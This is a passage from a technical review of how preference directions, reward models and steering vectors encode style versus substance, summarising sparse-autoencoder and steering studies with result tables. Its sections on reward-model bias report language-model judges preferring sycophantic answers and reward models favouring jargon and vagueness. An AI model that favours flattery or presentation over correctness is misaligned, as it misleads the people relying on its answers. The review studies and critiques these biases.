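A direction can rank most pairs correctly while relying mainly on tone and layout. You can't detect this from accuracy alone, because in ordinary preference data the better answer is often also better presented. Researchers have therefore tried, usually with sparse autoencoders, to break what models learn from preferences into named features and work out how much of it concerns style.

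### Early work on small models

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, studied models with 70 million to two billion parameters. After training some of them with DPO on HH-RLHF, they fitted classifiers to sparse-autoencoder outputs from five layers. The classifiers told good texts from bad ones at least 99.9% of the time, but the texts were rewrites designed to be positive or negative, so the task may have been easy. In another experiment, the reward was a sum of fixed sentiment scores for words. Estimates of those scores from the activations barely correlated with the true scores (the best rank correlation was 0.093).

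In 2024, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examined a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and found features that changed its scores for superficial reasons. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the score, and web addresses lowered it. Switching off the relevant features usually removed only part of the difference in score. A reader then searched the dataset for web addresses, without using an autoencoder, and found 940 pairs with one only in the rejected response, against 199 with one only in the chosen response. That imbalance explains much of why links lowered the score, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's observation that workers often preferred replies with broken links.

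### An adapter that can only change named features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, made the learned preference itself readable. They froze two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters, and used existing sparse autoencoders for them. At one layer, a small trainable network (the adapter) reads the activation x and outputs a list v with one number per autoencoder feature. A positive number turns the feature up, a negative one turns it down, and zero leaves it alone. The autoencoder's decoder converts the list back into an ordinary activation, and the model continues with

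x + Decoder(v)

The adapter therefore has to express whatever it learns as changes to features that have descriptions. Its training objective is SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model. SimPO minimises

−E[log sigmoid(β × (log-probability per token of chosen − log-probability per token of rejected) − γ)]

where γ is the margin by which the chosen response should win. A penalty on v keeps the changes few, at an average of 95 features per token in the small model and 58 in the large one. The pairs came from a version of UltraFeedback that a reward model had annotated, so any taste for style in the labels may be that model's rather than people's.

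A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions into groups that included "alignment" features, which concern ethics, safety or honesty, and "style" features, which concern list formatting, markup, punctuation and the like. In the small model, style features make up 19% of the normally active features but about 50% of those the adapter used, while the share of alignment features falls from 23% to 13%. In the large model, the style share rises from 12% to about 42%, and the alignment share falls from 19% to 9%. Ferrao and colleagues interpret these shifts as suppression of alignment concepts, but the smaller alignment share could also mean that the adapter mostly left those features unchanged.

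To see which changes mattered, they set the adapter's output to zero for one category at a time and measured the loss again. They also trained new adapters that couldn't change the style features.

| Condition | Loss, Gemma 2 2B | Loss, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
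| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Switching off the style features undoes 58% of the improvement in the small model and 21% in the large one, compared with 1% and 6% for the alignment features. Ferrao and colleagues emphasise the improvement lost per feature, which is nearly 37 times as high for style as for alignment in the small model and nearly six times as high in the large one. This average counts every feature in a category, including any that the adapter rarely touches. The ratios for the total improvement lost are about 51 and 3.6. In the large model, more than half of the improvement remains with both categories switched off, so most of what that adapter learned was neither "style" nor "alignment" as the classifier defined them.

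For the large model, removing style features after training raises the loss by 0.75, but training without them from the start raises it by only 0.16 (last row of the table). Style was evidently a convenient way to lower the loss but not the only one, unless the remaining features carry some of the same stylistic information. When the adapter was trained without style features, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 for the small model and from 62.1 to 62.8 for the large one.

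Generalising from this experiment is risky, because the adapters damaged the models. On AlpacaEval, the large model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2% with the full adapter and recovered only to 5.6% without style features. With the full adapter, it also solved no problems on a school mathematics test, while the same model fully retrained with SimPO solved 77.8%. The adapter lowered the loss in a different way from ordinary retraining, which may therefore rely on style to a different degree. Ferrao and colleagues also report that fixed steering vectors couldn't lower the loss adequately, so the adapter is imperfect evidence of what a single preference direction contains.

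### Conversational habits instead of formatting

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, stayed closer to the difference in means and found a different mixture. For each UltraFeedback response, they calculated the share of tokens on which each sparse feature was active, then subtracted the rejected response's share from the chosen one's. Averaging these differences over all pairs would give an ordinary difference in means. They instead kept a separate average for each feature of the prompt:

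A(i, j) = E[g(i) × d(j)]

Here g(i) is 1 if feature i is unusually frequent in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and d(j) is the chosen-minus-rejected difference for response feature j. For a new prompt, the method adds up the rows of A for the prompt's 32 most frequent features. It then reduces the 16 response features with the lowest totals wherever they are active as the model writes. The same response feature can therefore count in favour of a response to one kind of prompt and against it for another, as in the earlier example of short factual answers and long tutorials.

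To examine what A had learned on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, GPT-5 mini was used to describe and sort the 50 response features with the highest totals over all prompts and the 50 with the lowest. It classed 62 of the 100 as discourse features, which manage the conversation (filler phrases, polite openings, requests for clarification), compared with 15 of 50 randomly chosen features. It classed 12 of the 100 as concerning content, compared with 18 of the 50 random ones. Six concerned structure, and only one was directly about safety.

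The method partly explains the lack of formatting. Counting tokens, like averaging over a response, gives more weight to a chatty tone than to an occasional bullet marker. Wedgwood and colleagues point out that summing over all prompts also favours features that recur in any conversation, because topics mostly cancel out. Neither this scheme nor that of Ferrao and colleagues has a category for correctness, so if a feature tracked whether a step in a proof was valid, the classifier would have had to put it in another category.

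Wedgwood and colleagues also tested how much data the method needs. The table shows MT-Bench scores with the full dataset of 61,000 prompts and with only 250 pairs. GPT-4o grades the answers. The "dense direction" is a single vector computed from the same kind of data without an autoencoder.

| Model | Starting model | DSPA, all / 250 | Dense direction, all / 250 | DPO, all / 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
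| Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 | 4.39 / 3.95 | 4.32 / 3.97 | 4.36 / 3.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 | 5.02 / 4.82 | 4.36 / 4.47 | 5.05 / 4.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.12 | 4.86 / 4.69 | 4.48 / 4.51 | 5.52 / 4.34 |

With 250 pairs, DSPA keeps about two thirds of its gain on the larger Gemma model and three quarters on Qwen, but almost none on the small Gemma model. Wedgwood and colleagues describe the small model's score as stable down to 100 pairs, which seems to mean stable at about the starting model's level. A stable score also doesn't show that two samples of pairs would select the same features. Since the method mostly changes conversational habits, a judge that favors those habits could score the answers higher even if they are no more useful. Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that DSPA's answers on AlpacaEval were slightly shorter than the starting model's for the two Gemma models, so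 a preference for longer answers doesn't explain those results.

### How often do preference models and people disagree about style?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested the effect of style by holding an answer's content roughly fixed. The five features they tested were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each one, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, the effects of rewriting itself couldn't easily explain a preference between them. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models trained on Skywork data and three commercial language models acting as judges.

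On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure. The commercial models preferred the sycophantic version 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Two judges choosing at random would disagree on half of all pairs, so these disagreement rates should be compared with 50%. Reward models and people chose the sycophantic version at similar rates, so their disagreement of about 40% on individual pairs may come largely from people having no strong view. Disagreement well above 50%, as with jargon and vagueness, can't come from indifference. It means that the models tend to prefer what people tend to reject, so these two are the clear failures of the reward models.

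The problem is only mild in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used jargon, that response was labelled as the better one 54.4% of the time. On the constructed pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model and −0.12 with those of people. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn small imbalances into much stronger preferences.

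### Isn't style part of what people want?

A list can make an answer easier to use, and choosing it for that reason isn't a mistake. In the same Skywork sample, the labels favoured the structured response 65.5% of the time when the other had no structure. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated each feature, people's preference for structure was stronger than in the training labels, and their preference for jargon was weaker. Jargon therefore looks like a confound that accompanies good answers, while structure looks like a real preference, so a correction that treats both as biases would wrongly penalise structure.

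A sensible target for a style feature is the rate at which people choose it when the content is the same, which may be far from 50%. But these rates were measured on short English questions with participants in Britain and the United States. They are also averages, so they hide the preferences of minorities, such as the Community Alignment annotators who prefer prose to lists.

People can also like a style without being willing to accept a worse answer to get it. The objection justifies giving style some weight in a preference direction, but it doesn't establish how much correctness people would give up for a better layout.

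### How far can the feature names be trusted?

Both studies of UltraFeedback depend on automatic labels. Ferrao and colleagues used a classifier whose agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report that style still mattered more under pessimistic assumptions about the classifier's errors. But the features that their larger adapter amplified most include "French instructions/computer terms" and "Medical/health statistics", which don't obviously indicate a preference for style or anything else. Wedgwood and colleagues didn't have people systematically check their descriptions.

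The features may also be the wrong units. Marks and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can learn combinations of features, or features that aren't in the original activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested on 113 classification tasks whether adding classifiers trained on sparse features improves on ordinary classifiers alone. Adding them didn't help on average when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, plain logistic regression did better than the sparse-feature classifiers with mislabelled examples and on data that differed from the training set. Simple methods also matched the autoencoders at spotting spurious patterns in datasets.

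That study measured classification accuracy, so it doesn't show that the names are wrong, but it does weaken the case for starting with an autoencoder. Counting words, list items and web addresses in chosen and rejected responses takes less work, and the counts need no interpretation. Sparse features are most useful for suggesting properties that nobody thought to count, which a researcher can then test by editing the text.

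### Five checks for a preference direction

The checks below need only the preference pairs, the model and some extra test pairs. The last column distinguishes published tests from inferences based on the arithmetic in earlier sections.

| Check | Failure it detects | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compare vectors from two halves of the data | Too few pairs, or too little agreement among them | Close to Braun's published comparison of subsets with a reference vector |
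| Repeat the analysis with shuffled labels | A result that doesn't depend on what people preferred | Inference; Luo and colleagues' random heads are a similar control |
| Test on pairs matched for length and format | A direction that contains only style | Inference; Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the reverse test, with matched content |
| Test on pairs where style and correctness conflict | Too much weight on style | Kumar and colleagues did this with personal statements instead of style |
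| Steer in both directions | A vector that disturbs the model without controlling the behaviour | Published tests by Panickssery and colleagues |

One way to measure the noise in a direction is to split the pairs at random, compute a vector from each half and take the cosine, c, between the two vectors. If the noise in the two halves is independent, the vector from all the pairs has a cosine of about √(2c / (1 + c)) with the one that unlimited pairs would give, so a c of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.82. Pairs that share a prompt or template belong in the same half, because otherwise their common quirks will raise c. A high c doesn't rule out a confound such as length.

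One way to check whether a direction reflects the preferences in the data is to shuffle the labels, using a coin toss for each pair to decide whether to swap chosen and rejected, and then redo the whole analysis, including any search for the best layer or strength. The new difference in means should be shorter. With 100 pairs whose differences have equal lengths and an average cosine of 0.25 with the true direction, the real vector should be about 2.7 times as long as a shuffled one. If the average cosine is 0.1, it should be only 1.4 times as long. For steering, the shuffled vector should be scaled to the real vector's length. If it then improves a benchmark as much as the real vector does, the preferences in the data didn't cause the improvement. Uncentred PCA always fails this check because it ignores the labels.

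A direction that measures only length and layout does no better than chance on matched pairs, where both answers have the same length and layout. Matching is necessary even when the labels come from a numerical reward. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning, and the high-reward ones were longer. But the matched-pair test is easy to pass. In the correctness-and-length example, any direction with a positive weight on correctness gets every matched pair right, even if it gives length nearly as much weight.

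In **conflict pairs**, the correct answer has the less attractive style. In the same example, the difference in means was (0.74, 0.70) when the correct answer was longer in 90% of pairs. This direction still scores a correct answer 0.04 higher than a wrong answer that is one unit longer. The direction from hurried annotators, (0.375, 0.475), scores the longer, wrong answer higher. Gradually increasing the difference in length shows how much extra length offsets one unit of correctness, which is 1.06 units for the first direction and 0.79 for the second. People should judge the same pairs, because their choices show how much weight on style is too much.

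Researchers can test a steering vector in both directions by measuring a behaviour with the vector added, with it subtracted and without it. Half the difference between the first two scores is the vector's directional effect. Their average minus the unsteered score is the common shift, which occurs whichever way the vector points. For Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector, the directional effect is 0.19 and the common shift is 0.07. For their sycophancy vector, the figures are 0.02 and −0.05, so that vector mostly disturbed the model. Measuring correctness and the number of list items separately in this way would show which of them a preference vector controls.

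### Correcting a direction that fails

If the preference pairs contain enough cases where style and correctness vary separately, regression can remove the confound without new data. Otherwise, researchers have to change the data, as Movva and colleagues did by swapping labels, or intervene in the model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and retrained the reward models on these new pairs and some ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Overall scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

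For structure, however, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. This is probably because the new pairs include the feature only in the rejected response, which teaches the model that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. That suits jargon, which people dislike, but not lists, which they like. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by putting randomly chosen personal statements in front of both chosen and rejected responses. For style, it might be better to have people label the constructed pairs, so that responses with each feature win as often as people prefer them. This is an inference from the two designs, and neither study tested it.

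*SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to correct an existing reward model without retraining. The method compares responses written in different formats, finds the sparse features that change with the format, and suppresses them when the model scores a response. SARM allows similar edits, but only in a reward model built around sparse features from the start. Completely suppressing a feature for lists would also remove any real preference people have for lists.

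*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a steering vector in the space of sparse features. It starts from BiPO but gives the vector one entry per autoencoder feature. At each token, the method encodes the activation as features, adds the vector, sets negative values to zero and decodes the result. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Training changes only the vector. The paper calls the method reference-free, although its loss still divides by the original model's probabilities.

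In the main test, a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model answered questions about everyday customs in countries that share a language, such as Brazil and Portugal. Some questions named the country, and in others the model had to infer it from dialect and context. The table shows averages over both kinds of question, plus an average over four other behaviours, including hallucination and power-seeking. A language model graded the open-ended answers.

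| Test | Unsteered | Contrastive activation addition | Averaged sparse features | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, multiple choice | 24.1% | 41.0% | 39.4% | 28.9% | 41.7% |
| Arabic, multiple choice | 19.3% | 20.0% | 22.7% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Portuguese, open-ended | 5.49 | 2.60 | 5.45 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic, open-ended | 3.00 | 2.10 | 2.93 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Four other behaviours | 1.65 | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.76 |

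YaPO does best in three of the five rows, though its lead over simple averaging on the Portuguese multiple-choice questions is under one point. BiPO scores highest on open-ended Portuguese, and contrastive activation addition has the best average on the other behaviours, even though it ruins the open-ended answers about customs. YaPO's clearest advantage is that it trains faster. In the training runs that Bounhar and colleagues show, its loss fell below 0.1 in under 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600.

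None of these tests puts style and substance in conflict. Training in sparse space still rewards whatever separates chosen from rejected responses, so a confound in the pairs will end up in the vector. The objective also doesn't penalize the number of features used, so the vector could spread over many. In sparse space, however, a researcher can see which features the vector changes and exclude some of them, as Ferrao and colleagues did when they trained adapters without style features. Conflict pairs would then show whether the remaining features still favour the better-presented answer over the correct one.

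## How well do the directions carry over to new tasks, users and combinations?

A direction can rank held-out pairs correctly and still fail in use, because held-out pairs resemble the ones that produced it. Developers usually want a direction they can compute from one kind of text and use on another, that suits a particular user, and that works alongside other directions. The studies below test these properties separately. All of them include a version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain why their results differ so much.

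### Mathematics and code

La Cava and Tagarelli got the most favourable results, using vectors computed from 100 pairs of mathematics or programming answers. The table shows the share of problems each model solved with no vector, with the vector for the problems' subject and with the vector for the other subject.

| Model | Maths: no vector | Maths vector | Coding vector | Coding: no vector | Coding vector | Maths vector |
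|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Llama 8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

On both the coding and mathematics tests, the vector for the subject being tested adds 7 points on average and the other vector adds almost nothing, which suggests that each vector captures something specific to its subject. This pattern does not hold for every model. The coding vector lowers the mathematics scores of the two smallest models, and the mathematics vector lowers Llama 3B's coding score by 6.7% in relative terms. In OLMo, the coding vector improves mathematics slightly more than the mathematics vector does. On five tests of general knowledge and common sense, scores change by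 about 1% or less on average, except for Llama 3B, which loses 3.2% with the mathematics vector and somewhat less with the coding vector.

La Cava and Tagarelli used a grid search to choose the strength, the layer, the token position and even the random sample of 100 pairs, which inflates these gains. They don't describe using a separate set of problems to make these choices. The best strength ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the model and subject, and 1.0 was too high for every model.

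The scores on the other subject roughly show how far a result can move without tuning. They changed by −5 to +4 points, with a standard deviation of about 3. If a vector had no real effect and each setting moved the score randomly by that much, the best of 60 independent settings would gain about 7 points, which is the average gain in the table. Neighbouring settings aren't independent, so luck probably explains less than the full gain. The test would need to be repeated on problems not used in the search.

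A correct answer doesn't always show better reasoning either. In one printed example, the problem is to find what percentage of James's 30 teeth a dentist fixes if he drills 4 and caps 7 more than he drills. The steered one-billion-parameter Llama gives the correct answer, 50%. But it gets the 15 fixed teeth by subtracting the 11 capped teeth from the 26 undrilled ones, when it should have added 4 and 11.

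La Cava and Tagarelli also compared steering with two kinds of preference training, DPO and the related method SimPO, using up to 10,000 preference pairs for the training. On mathematics, the steered models beat the trained ones by 2% to 29%, apart from a tie with SimPO on the smallest Llama. On coding, the steered models beat SimPO by 9% to 28% on four models and tied with it on the fifth.

This is weaker evidence against preference training than it appears, because the training seems to have changed the models very little, while the steering settings were the best from a search. With 10,000 pairs, DPO made a single pass in batches of 256, or about 39 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 20. The reported margins imply that the trained Llama 3B and OLMo scored about 0.62 and 0.75 on mathematics, the same as the original models.

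Preferences in mathematics and coding are also unusually easy cases. La Cava and Tagarelli chose these subjects because anyone can check the answers, and nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. Preferences about tone or values vary by person and task.

### Style preferences in summaries and emails

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering vectors for 36 style preferences, from bullet points to sarcasm and rhyme, on a Qwen model and a Llama model. For each style, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions to use or avoid it, along with short questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model to be steered answered the questions under these instructions, and a judge model removed answers that ignored them. Each vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of answers, taken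 over all response tokens. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that expressed the style most while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or above on five questions.

On short questions, six styles were among the ten most successful in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least successful in both: tweets, third-person narration, question-and-answer structure, rhyme, conditional sentences and screenplays. The success of some styles depended on the model, as emojis worked well in Qwen and onomatopoeia worked well in Llama.

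Subbiah and colleagues explain the pattern this way: vectors work best for common styles that affect the whole response, and worst for unusual styles that affect only parts of it, such as rhyme at the ends of lines. This is plausible, because averaging over a whole response would dilute a local style, but several results don't fit. Vectors work well for capitals used for emphasis, which affect only a few words, and badly for third-person narration, which runs through the whole text. How familiar a style is to the model may matter more than how much of the response it covers.

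Many styles became much weaker when the same vectors were applied while the models summarized articles or wrote emails about supplied documents. This happened more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly in both models, but the tweet style scored much higher on the new tasks, perhaps because a summary is already short.

Part of this change may come from the measurements. GPT-4.1 mini graded the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o graded the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. The grades also include any style the text would have shown without the vector. Without steering, an answer about improving one's public speaking will often address the reader as "you" and use headings, while a news summary usually won't. The vectors for those two styles may therefore have looked stronger on the short questions than they were.

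Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors used for monitoring could have the same problem, since a direction that detects a trait in short answers may not detect it in other text. They didn't test this.

### Do vectors for values match the people who hold them?

The per-user vectors from PRISM hardly beat chance, but Diaconescu built them by mixing four directions for toxic content. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) described each person more broadly, using a survey that scores 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring. It took 152 varied profiles from 959 American respondents.

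Their language models then gave advice in situations where two values conflict. In one, a cousin wonders whether to organise help for an exhausted aunt who has asked the family not to make a fuss. For each value, the method takes the person's score relative to their own average and multiplies it by the value's relevance to the situation (0, ½ or 1). It then steers the model towards the two values with the highest products.

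Each value's vector came from about 137 pairs of short answers, with one answer in each pair expressing the value and the other not. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also trained a separate DPO adapter for each value on longer versions of these pairs, because adapters trained on the short answers produced advice that was too brief. The match in the table is the rank correlation between a person's values and the values GPT-4o mini found in the advice. Another judge graded the logic of the advice from 1 to 5.

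| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Logic | Qwen3 8B: match | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.07 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 | 0.08 | 4.01 |
| Whole value profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 | 0.40 | 2.90 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 | 0.54 | 3.49 |
| Steering vectors | 0.34 | 3.46 | 0.34 | 3.24 |
| DPO adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 | 0.25 | 3.98 |
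| Steering vectors and selected values in the prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 | 0.54 | 2.74 |
| DPO adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 | 0.59 | 3.30 |

Steering clearly improves the match in both models, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose its settings using situations that were not in the final test. But naming the selected values in the prompt improves the match more in both models and lowers the logic score less. Adding steering to that prompt improves the match further on Llama. On Qwen, it doesn't improve the match and lowers the logic score by three quarters of a point, though the Qwen settings had less tuning. DPO does slightly better than steering on Llama and clearly worse on Qwen, so neither method is better on both models.

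Steering also helps some users more than others. With Llama, it raises the match from 0.19 to 0.47 for users whose top value is tradition, and from −0.04 to 0.15 for those who most value dominance over others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that values like power and status conflict with the model's cautious, helpful defaults. The training pairs could also contribute, since many set one value against a competing one. A vector for achievement may therefore also steer the model away from caring, even for a user who holds both values strongly.

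To check for effects on other values, 51 people rated the values expressed in advice from the original model and from the model with selected values in its prompt. Prompting raised the ratings for the selected values by 0.19 on a six-point scale and barely changed the others. The raters didn't see advice from the model steered with the vectors, so their ratings don't show whether the vectors affect other values. The study also measured whether advice matched a survey profile, but didn't test whether the person with that profile preferred it.

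### From survey statements to moral judgements

The advice test used new situations of the same type as the training data. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* by Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tests a larger change between training and test. The training data are 594 first-person statements about ten values. One statement about achievement describes a person who likes to aim high and works hard to get there. The test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer refused to lend a large sum to a friend struggling financially. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to judge that the writer was in the wrong.

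Nie and colleagues tried to reduce one value at a time in three models. In one method, they fine-tuned the model to rate statements about the target value 1 out of 6 while keeping its usual ratings for the other values. For DPO and steering, they made contrast pairs by having a language model write an opposing statement for each original one. They computed the steering vectors at two places in a layer, the attention output and the output of the whole layer.

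The score in the next table measures how much probability moves from the verdict that reflects caring strongly about the value to the one that reflects caring little. Each percentage point that moves directly between them counts as 2, and a point that moves to a neutral verdict counts for less.

| Model | Fine-tuning on ratings | DPO | Steering, attention output | Steering, layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
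| Falcon3 7B | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | −3.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

Both methods that use contrast pairs average close to zero or below it. For steering, large effects in opposite directions partly cancel in the averages. On Llama, the layer-output vectors score +7.3 for self-direction and +5.0 for universalism (concern for all people and nature), but −5.1 for security and −15.8 for achievement. A developer couldn't tell from the survey statements which way a vector would shift these judgements. Tan and colleagues found wrong-way shifts on individual inputs, and here they affect whole values.

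The wording of the statements also matters. Fine-tuning on ratings failed for conformity in all three models, with scores of −3.6, −2.4 and −3.0. Nie and colleagues noticed that three quarters of the conformity statements contained words about restraint, such as "follow" or "obey". When GPT-4o rewrote them to describe something the speaker actively does, the scores rose to +3.6, +2.8 and +2.0. Rewriting the universalism statements in the opposite way lowered Qwen's score from +14.6 to −11.8. GPT-4o was told to keep the value the same but may not always have done so. The researchers tried the rewrites only with fine-tuning, so the effect on steering vectors is unknown.

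Nie and colleagues used new survey questions to measure side effects on other values. Fine-tuning lowered the target value's rating by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average and changed the other values' ratings by 0.2 to 0.6. These figures again exclude steering. The moral judgement results have some uncertainty because GPT-4o decided which value each post was about and which verdict went with it. Two people checked 290 of these decisions and found most reasonable.

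### Adding several vectors at once

Most people have more than one preference, so a developer may want to add several vectors at once. Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways of doing this with pairs of styles: removing the overlap between the two vectors before adding them, putting the vectors in different layers, averaging them at their tuned strengths, and scaling both to length 1 before averaging. The first and third methods are the same as the second when the two styles are tuned for different layers. The table gives the average style and coherence scores, both out of 100. On their own, the vectors had average style scores of about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

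| Method | Qwen: style | Coherence | Llama: style | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed | 47 | 37 | 57 | 56 |
| Different layers | 50 | 41 | 53 | 48 |
| Average at tuned strengths | 45 | 48 | 52 | 65 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 37 | 97 | 46 | 95 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56 | 76 | 49 | 88 |

Style scores fall by at least 15 points with every method, and only the equal-length averages keep the text coherent. One style also tends to dominate. In Qwen at layer 20, for example, the two styles scored 63 and 50. When Subbiah and colleagues tested summaries and emails and combined up to four vectors, most methods scored zero or below for style on a scale from −2 to 2.

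Some of this loss follows from geometry. If n vectors are at right angles and each has length s, their sum has length s√n, so four vectors at full strength push the activation twice as far as one. If damage to other answers grows with the square of the distance, as in the theory by Wolf and colleagues, four vectors do four times the damage of one. To limit the damage to that of one vector, each of the four has to be used at half strength.

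Equal-length averaging weakens the vectors even faster. Its total strength was fixed at about twice the length of a typical vector, so each style gets one typical length when two are combined and half that when four are. When the vectors were tuned separately, the strengths tried ranged from one to five times each vector's own length. Many styles were therefore probably applied too weakly in combination. The combined vector also gets shorter as styles are added, which would explain why coherence rose. Subbiah and colleagues say the total strength probably needs retuning for each number of vectors.

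Poole and Jahanbakhsh found the same limit with values. They used only two vectors per situation because adding more diluted each one's effect and made the text less stable. Selecting the preferences that matter for the current prompt therefore seems more practical than applying a person's whole profile at once.

### Combining preferences in the weights

Developers can also combine preferences by adding vectors to the model's weights. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) built such vectors from the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. For each quality, they trained one copy of a model with DPO on the original labels and another on swapped labels, then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's.

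The subtraction removes changes that have nothing to do with the preference. If training on these responses shifts the weights by s regardless of the labels, and the labels add p in one copy and −p in the other, the copies differ from the starting model by s + p and s − p, so subtracting one from the other leaves 2p. A preference for length would remain, because swapping the labels reverses it along with every other difference between chosen and rejected responses.

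At least for the first training step, adding the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors with equal weight resembles training only on pairs where the same response is both more helpful and more harmless. Such a pair contributes twice, while the two contributions cancel if the labels disagree. The sum therefore reaches a compromise by ignoring the difficult cases. Giving helpfulness more weight makes those cases count again, in favor of the more helpful response.

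The next table shows the scores GPT-4o gave for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order. Reward Soup uses reinforcement learning to train one model for each quality, then averages the models' weights. Safe-RLHF maximises helpfulness while limiting harm. The safety-first version of DPO compares two responses on helpfulness only if both are safe.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
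|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.55 / 8.65 | 5.81 / 8.60 | 4.90 / 8.70 |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.36 / 7.48 | 5.94 / 8.44 | 3.40 / 8.47 |
| Safety-first DPO | 5.34 / 6.37 | 5.60 / 6.53 | 4.90 / 6.31 |
| Preference vectors | 5.64 / 7.89 | 6.09 / 8.04 | 4.97 / 7.36 |

The preference vectors have the highest helpfulness scores on all three models, but only by 0.07 to 0.16 points, and Reward Soup is more harmless by 0.56 to 1.34 points. The vectors do better than safety-first DPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Part of that advantage could come from adding 2p, which moves the weights twice as far along the preference as ordinary training would.

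Liang and colleagues report that scaling the two vectors changes helpfulness and harmlessness smoothly, and that developers can add more preferences without repeating the earlier training. Each new preference still needs two training runs, whereas an activation vector needs none. But a fixed activation vector adds the same shift to the activations for every prompt, while a change to the weights can produce shifts that vary in size and direction with the prompt.

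### Weights on named scores

When responses are scored separately on named qualities like helpfulness and brevity, a preference is a set of weights on those scores. A developer can calculate the combined score for any weights, including those of a user unlike anyone in the training data. But a language model that learns to produce high-scoring responses is trained on only some combinations of weights.

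Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with scores for helpfulness and brevity of (9, 3), (7, 6) and (3, 9). If w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on brevity, the first response is best when w is above 0.6, the second when w is between about 0.43 and 0.6, and the third when w is lower. If training covers only users with w between 0.5 and 1, it never favors the third response. A user with w = 0.2 would then probably get the second response, which has a weighted score of 6.2 for them, instead of the third, which has 7.8.

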